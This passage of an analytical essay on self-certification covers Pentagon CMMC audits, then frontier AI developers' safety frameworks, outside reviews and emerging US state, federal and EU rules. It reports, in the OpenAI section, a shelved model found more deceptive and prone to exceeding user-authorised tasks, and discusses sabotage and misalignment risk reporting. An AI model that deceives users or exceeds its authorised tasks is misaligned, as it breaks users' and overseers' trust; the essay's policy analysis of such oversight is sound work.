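The responses only partly supported the official account of the costs. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a blog post from a company that sells CMMC services, summarises reporting on internal Pentagon documents covering 997 responses, 509 of them from defence companies. Some respondents complained about the price of outside audits. But respondents also frequently mentioned software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information they had to protect, and suspending the audits removes none of these.

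In late October Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, they included:

- more consistent guidance for assessors;
- clearer marking of controlled information and clearer rules on which systems need protection;
- credit for work that a contractor has already done under other cybersecurity schemes;
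- different deadlines for fixing some gaps;
- a move to the latest version of the NIST requirements;
- possibly a narrower restart of Phase II.

These were options without official approval. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

A narrower Phase II would answer the strongest objection to the old plan, since fewer audits would need fewer auditors. It would also keep some outside checks where a leak would do the most damage. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues against loosening the standard. MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation that has been through government security assessments, had earlier called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity".

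Some contractors may get audits anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, an audit firm, in which most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it. The respondents, as Redspin's contacts, are probably keener on certification than the average contractor. But a certificate can reassure large contractors about their suppliers. Many American helmet makers likewise paid for outside tests that the law did not require.

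### The False Claims Act

Without outside audits, the main legal check on a contractor's statements is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, which gives employees a reason to report a false score.

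MORSE Corp, a defence contractor, paid $4.6 million to settle such a case, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*. The Justice Department said the company had reported a high score and left it in place for months after a consultant found the true score was far below zero. The Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled another case for $875,000. The false statement is enough for such a case, so the government does not have to show that anyone stole data.

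As a rough guide to how much this might deter a dishonest firm, suppose a contractor could save $388,600 by ignoring the requirements and lying about it. With a penalty of $4.6 million, lying would save money on average only if the chance of discovery were below about 8%. With a penalty of $875,000, the threshold would be about 44%. Real cases are more complicated because damages depend on what the government paid and a firm may also lose future contracts. But small contractors generally have smaller contracts, so the threat may be weakest for the firms that find compliance hardest to afford.

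Ramish and Prince, who advise contractors, think the suspension may increase contractors' legal risk because investigators will look harder at firms' own statements. That could make some contractors more careful. However, the Act punishes a lie after the government has relied on it, by which time stolen designs may already be abroad. It also does little about honest mistakes, which an auditor could find and the contractor could fix.

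### The software attestation form

The federal government also tried self-certification for the software it buys. President Biden ordered stronger software security in May 2021, after hackers reached government networks through a supplier's product. Under the policy that followed, software companies had to sign a common form declaring that they used secure development practices. The government published the final form in March 2024. Most companies could assess themselves, so the form resembled the Pentagon's self-assessments more than its planned audits.

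In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the form as a government-wide requirement and let each agency decide what to ask of its suppliers. Agencies can still use the form, but no government-wide system of outside assessment replaced the requirement. The change also removed a source of legal liability for software companies that no agency asks for a declaration, because they have made no statement for the government to challenge. A defence contractor that reports a false score can still face a False Claims Act case.

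## What frontier AI developers certify about themselves

Frontier AI developers mostly write their own requirements, in their safety frameworks, and then judge whether they have met them. Defence contractors, by contrast, now certify that they meet 110 security requirements written by the American government. California, New York and the European Union now require some AI developers to have a safety framework, but the companies still decide much of what goes into it.

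### From a test to a release decision

A developer writing a framework names the capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, chooses tests for them, sets a threshold for each, and states which safeguards it will add when a model crosses one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls these if-then commitments. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons.

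Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a model that passes may still be unable to help an amateur in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test this, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

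In doubtful cases, Anthropic says it has applied safeguards as a precaution. These include classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It explains its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months, and publishes a separate analysis if it releases a much more capable model in between.

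| Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Test the models and draft the Risk Report | Anthropic's own experts |
| Criticise the draft | Other staff, usually with some trusted outsiders |
| Decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy |
| Learn of the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the board |
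| Approve the report as well | The board and the Trust, but only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway |
| Review the report from outside | An independent organisation, if the Trust asks, or if a model crosses a separate threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic redacts the public report heavily |

For the weapons threshold, nobody outside Anthropic has to agree before a release. The company commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

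### A step towards regulation

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued for such policies the same month. It said companies could adopt them quickly and try out methods that regulators could use later.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. They also agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders would play in checking their compliance. By early 2026, Anthropic and 11 other companies had frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI.

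Anthropic hoped that such policies would become voluntary industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". The frameworks are therefore interim only by stated intention, which is a weak commitment. Nobody set a date for the laws, and companies cannot pass laws themselves. Anthropic still thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties decided which developers' safety arguments were adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation in November that would include audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, and limits on the speed of development.

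### Version 3.0 and the pause commitment

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that central promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

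| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Sabotage the company or institution that relies on it | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
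| Automate research or speed it up dramatically | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test its models' alignment systematically | Make a strong argument that even hackers backed by powerful states, or the company's own chief executive, could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations in the first two rows but does not guarantee it. The gap is widest in the third row, where the recommended security would probably have to resist the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations there on its own.

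Anthropic's main reason is competition. If one developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found that it could not use its thresholds to persuade others to act, because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly, and some safeguards Anthropic had expected to need later may be impossible for a single company to put in place. It cites a RAND report that described the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

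Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change because they worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would also have credibly shown that the company thought the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would not get the same reaction.

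But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have had a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. It also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a very burdensome response. They came to think it was better to be honest about these limits than to keep a commitment the company would not follow.

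I find this a persuasive defence of dropping the promise, but it does not justify everything in version 3.0. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if its rivals were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. Competition also does not explain why the company should judge its own compliance. An outside reviewer costs far less than a pause, and a rival gains little from the delay. Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations do this work. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to use such organisations would help to create them.

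Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that are explicitly not hard commitments. Anthropic grades these itself. One goal was to build a method that finds holes in its weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, based on a comparison the company ran itself.

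### A threshold that moved

A company that writes its own standard can change it after struggling to meet it. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public log of policy revisions (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished a round of tests three days late. The same day, it published a new policy that extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The lapse was trivial and the reason for the change was sensible, but a contractor could not have changed a Pentagon deadline it had missed.

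The threshold for automating AI research has moved further. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model crossed it if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Anthropic would then have had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks of misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that it was becoming hard to be confident of this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the duty to write the case. By then, Anthropic had voluntarily done some of the same work in a published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

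The new threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Four more versions followed between April and July:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified that the threshold concerned progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers.
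- Version 3.3 (26 May) rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) revised the research threshold again, and reduced the number of employees who must be able to read an unredacted Risk Report from all regular staff to at least 200.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Fitting two such years of progress into one would bring an 81-fold gain. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects such a doubling and automated research plausibly accounts for much of it. If AI tools offset a slowdown from other causes, so that overall progress stays steady, the threshold is not met.

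Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covered the period to 15 July, a week after that revision. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The 1.5% gap between 1.97 and two is much too small to settle the matter when the underlying estimates are this uncertain.

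On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amended prospectus for selling its shares to the public, that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the announcement was closer to a statement of compliance than anything in the policy itself.

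If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic has to carry out the plan in the third row of the table and publish the results, with outside review, but it does not have to stop. It has promised to delay such a model only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as showing that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will not slow down alone.

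Some of these revisions would have been necessary whoever wrote the policy. Nobody had defined such a threshold before, and Anthropic admits this one has been difficult to put into practice. But when a public agency changes a rule, as the NIH did with its DNA guidelines after 1978, outsiders can usually comment first. To change its policy, Anthropic only has to consult the Trust and get its board's approval, and it can publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

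### What outside reviewers could see

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments voluntarily since 2025. METR (2025) examined a pilot report on sabotage, with access to unredacted drafts. METR (2026) was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how the models were being used. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had since appeared elsewhere.

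So an outside reviewer can find errors that a company's own staff missed, and Anthropic let this one say so publicly. The terms of these reviews have varied a great deal. When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it worked unpaid and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR signed off on the final text. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and their conclusions did not change.

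METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could state its main conclusions about risk freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since faster competitors could make everyone less safe. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement where they previously relied on Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable finding.

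All of this depends on Anthropic's consent. The Trust could have required an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not used that power. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators who spend time inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and says they will verify safety practices and report incidents. That would be closer to an inspection than a review of a finished document, though the company could presumably end the arrangement.

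### Eleven months without filters

The weapons filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 are the best evidence that its framework has changed its behaviour. The company developed them to comply with its own policy. They took work to build and had to be accurate enough not to block ordinary users. Other developers then adopted similar filters.

Anthropic also narrowed the accompanying security standard that month to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that the few employees able to steal one made little difference. A more serious problem came to light only in the August 2026 Risk Report. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes how, from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms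 where contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors, many of which lacked adequate screening.

Since 2024 the policy had allowed lighter safeguards for trusted users, on condition that Anthropic controlled access and monitored what they did. But the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. Anthropic later used another of its models to search the conversations, and that model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. The search gives some reassurance that no contractor got dangerous help, although the model could have missed something.

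The company had failed to apply its most important safeguard to millions of conversations for eleven months without noticing. An outside inspector might have missed this too, but would have had a reason to ask which traffic the filters covered. But the public knows about the failure because Anthropic disclosed it. Version 3.0 requires each Risk Report to describe departures from the safeguards in the previous one, and the requirement seems to have worked here. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Publishing both the failure and the higher estimate suggests that the company wasn't only trying to reassure people.

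### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's two main rivals, adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Under their 2025 versions, both companies also checked their own compliance. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule that decision. Google DeepMind's staff write a safety case, an argument that a model's risks are acceptable, and the company's own governance bodies decide whether it is good enough. Both companies use outside testers, but neither gives them a veto. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic had in its footnote.

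Outsiders who have graded the companies have given them low marks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got better than a D for its planning against existential risks. These grades cover safety practices in general and reflect the institute's own priorities, so they are weak evidence of whether each company kept to its framework.

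OpenAI has since provided the clearest case of a developer holding back a finished model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

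This shows that a developer's own tests can stop a release, which is more than many critics expected. It is weaker evidence that a framework would stop a profitable release. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons not to release it. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted but that mainly endangered other people.

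On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job.

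The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company may have good reasons to protect confidential information, and staff may disagree with it in good faith about what an outside evaluator needs to know. But when a company checks its own compliance, its employees are often the only people who can tell whether the checks are honest. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, the company has become less likely to hear about its own failures, and outsiders are even less likely to hear about them.

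## Laws and orders that put outside checks on AI developers

Frontier AI developers have mostly chosen their own outside reviewers and set the terms of the reviews, but governments have started to change this. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety, the European Union has rules backed by large fines, and the Trump administration has persuaded six companies to hire auditors. The administration has also begun to influence when companies release new models, although Congress has never passed a law giving it that role.

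### Six companies and a December deadline

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that six companies would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the full timetable:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
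- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These dates add detail to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the companies' leaders signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. The external auditor then assesses whether the controls work, and the board committee receives reports from everyone involved.

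Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. That tentative statement of intention is the only basis for calling the accord an interim regime.

Oddly, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to adopt the standards that the auditors will presumably use. The standards are also the companies' own. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards for internal controls". An auditor could help write them in January, but would then be checking its own work. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

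The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed the dates with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. That week its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the accord gives them no way to punish such a failure.

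### Release approvals without a licensing law

The government has other ways to put pressure on developers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

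The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice it removed the model from the whole public, probably because a company cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign. (Anthropic has since released later Fable models to the public.)

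On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said such a process should not "become the long-term default" but called it the best route to wider access, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). OpenAI had to wait to release the model generally until the administration gave "the green light", which Axios reported on 8 July. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) then reported that officials were deciding which companies could have early access to the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

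The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both argue that the June order set up an involuntary approval system in practice, though the two organisations have very different politics. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that has opposed Trump on many other subjects, but the sequence of events supports its case, because OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's product off the market. Still, the public evidence comes mostly from two companies in one summer, and it does not show that every new model now needs approval.

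#### The legal basis

The accord has no statutory basis. The June order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without citing a suitable statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department broad powers to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, including those inside the United States. Congress did not write the Act to certify the safety of American products. The voluntary framework therefore has no legal force of its own, and the main pressure on companies to cooperate comes from export control powers that Congress granted for another purpose. When a company cooperates, courts also have little to review, because officials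 can reply that the company agreed.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that this leaves unclear which models the framework covers. An outside body writes the standard and checks compliance, so it looks as if self-certification has been replaced, but the public cannot read the standard. American websites had a milder version of this problem in 2000, when the FTC demanded better privacy practices without naming a figure that would satisfy it.

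Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. A Center for American Progress article, also by Conner, gives two hypothetical examples. A president could let one political party use a new model before an election and refuse the other, or could hold back a model while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

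### California and New York

State laws are public and binding, but they let developers set most of the standard themselves. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that covers required topics, including how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, secure their models against theft and use outsiders to assess their work.

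SB 53 turns a voluntary framework into something close to a statement of compliance, but it does not set the thresholds or require outside assessment. Suppose a developer promises to test its most capable model for help with biological weapons every three months. If it tests after five months, it has broken its framework and therefore the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A competitor that promised yearly tests could also test after five months without breaking the law. The first developer can change its promise to every six months if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about their compliance.

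SB 53 is weaker than its predecessor, SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024 after technology companies opposed it. Newsom also commissioned an expert report whose recommendations shaped SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls the first a liability law and the second a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney. Anthropic supported SB 53 early but said it would prefer a consistent federal approach.

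New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. Like California's law, the act requires large developers to publish a framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report safety incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million.

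The federal government may challenge these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the states' laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois went further in July 2026 with an Act that requires annual outside audits from 1 January 2028. Californian legislators had twice tried to require audits, first with SB 1047, which would have started them in 2026. The July 2025 version of SB 53 also included annual audits, starting in 2030 to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

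SB 1047 called for auditors to assess compliance with the law itself, while the July 2025 version of SB 53 called for them to assess compliance with the developer's own safety protocols. An auditor checking only the law's requirements might ask whether the company had published a framework and reported incidents on time, while one checking only the framework would ask whether the company had run the tests it promised. The two tasks overlap in a law built like California's, because it requires developers to follow their frameworks.

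Neither kind of audit includes a review of whether a developer's commitments are adequate. A developer that promised yearly tests and ran them would pass, even if it needed to test far more often. Unless the Illinois auditors must also judge adequacy, the audits will mainly show whether developers keep their promises.

#### Licensed verification organisations

Under another proposal, a government would license private bodies to write detailed standards and certify developers against them. Fathom, an American non-profit that promotes the idea, calls them independent verification organisations. SB 813, a Californian bill of 2025, would have let the attorney general designate such bodies and given the developers they certified some protection against lawsuits over injuries or damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

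Supporters expect private bodies to hire experts and update standards faster than an agency could. But the more lenient certifiers could attract the less trustworthy developers, as Edelman found with privacy seals and their customers. Legal protection would make this worse, since a developer would have more to gain from an easy certificate. The government would have to inspect the certifiers and be ready to withdraw their licences.

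### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets different rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. Both sets of rules rely heavily on the provider's own assessment.

Providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act states these duties in general terms. Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that uses neither the code nor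 a standard must show the Commission in some other adequate way that it complies.

Like the first bicycle helmet standards, the code is therefore an interim measure with a promised replacement. The AI Act sets no date for that replacement, a standard on general-purpose models, and the Commission's original request to the standards bodies, in 2023, covered only high-risk systems.

Independent experts wrote the code after consulting nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to demonstrate its compliance another way.

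The safety chapter commits signatories to writing a framework, following it and sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. It also calls for independent outside evaluators. A signatory can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and openly but cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception deals with a shortage of evaluators without moving a deadline, but it gives companies little reason to help more evaluators enter the market.

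The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, roughly 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The risk of a fine that large could change a company's behaviour even if the Commission rarely inspected anyone.

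### High-risk systems "at least in an initial phase"

The Act explicitly adopts self-certification as a starting point for high-risk systems. Recital 125, part of the explanatory text before the articles, accepts that outside assessment is important because the systems are complex and risky, but limits it "at least in an initial phase", citing the current experience of professional certifiers. Providers generally assess their own systems when these are not part of another regulated product. The exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, but even their providers can often avoid using a notified body by applying harmonised standards in full.

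The Act sets no end date for this phase, but Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other high-risk systems without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity condition could delay the change indefinitely, because few firms will train AI assessors before the law creates work for them.

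The first phase has not started for most of these systems. Duties were supposed to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. The standards bodies were due to finish their work in 2025 but fell behind, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

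The delay resembles the extensions for laboratory tests in that lawmakers postponed the duties without removing them, though the main obstacle for AI was a lack of standards rather than a lack of assessors. Test makers will eventually need an outside assessor, whereas the makers of most high-risk AI systems will assess themselves and now have more time before they must do so.

### Four federal proposals

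Three bills in Congress would go well beyond the state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July with support from both parties. The duties in that version increased with the size of the developer and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The lawmakers presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, has since released the revised version that leaves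 stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, is still a discussion draft. It shares the basic structure of the other two bills and is more prescriptive than FRONTIER.

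Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

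The table compares these proposals with the measures already adopted. A dash marks a detail that remains to be confirmed.

| Measure | Who writes the standard | Who checks compliance | When it applies | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, on topics set by law | The developer; the attorney general can sue | Since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
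| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, on topics set by law | The developer, overseen by a state office | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois Act | — | An outside auditor, every year | Audits from January 2028 | — |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | EU lawmakers, with details in the code | The provider, overseen by the Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
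| EU rules for high-risk systems | EU lawmakers and standards bodies | Mostly the provider | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | The developer | An auditor the developer hires | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | No legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, unpublished | Federal agencies | Framework finished in August 2026 | None in the order |
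| FRONTIER Act | The developer and a new regulator | Independent auditors and the regulator | Not law | The government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator | The regulator | Not law | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator | The regulator, before release | Not law | No release without approval |
| Anthropic's draft | — | Outside evaluators, without a licence | Not law | The government could ask a court to block a model |

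### Reasons for and against the bills

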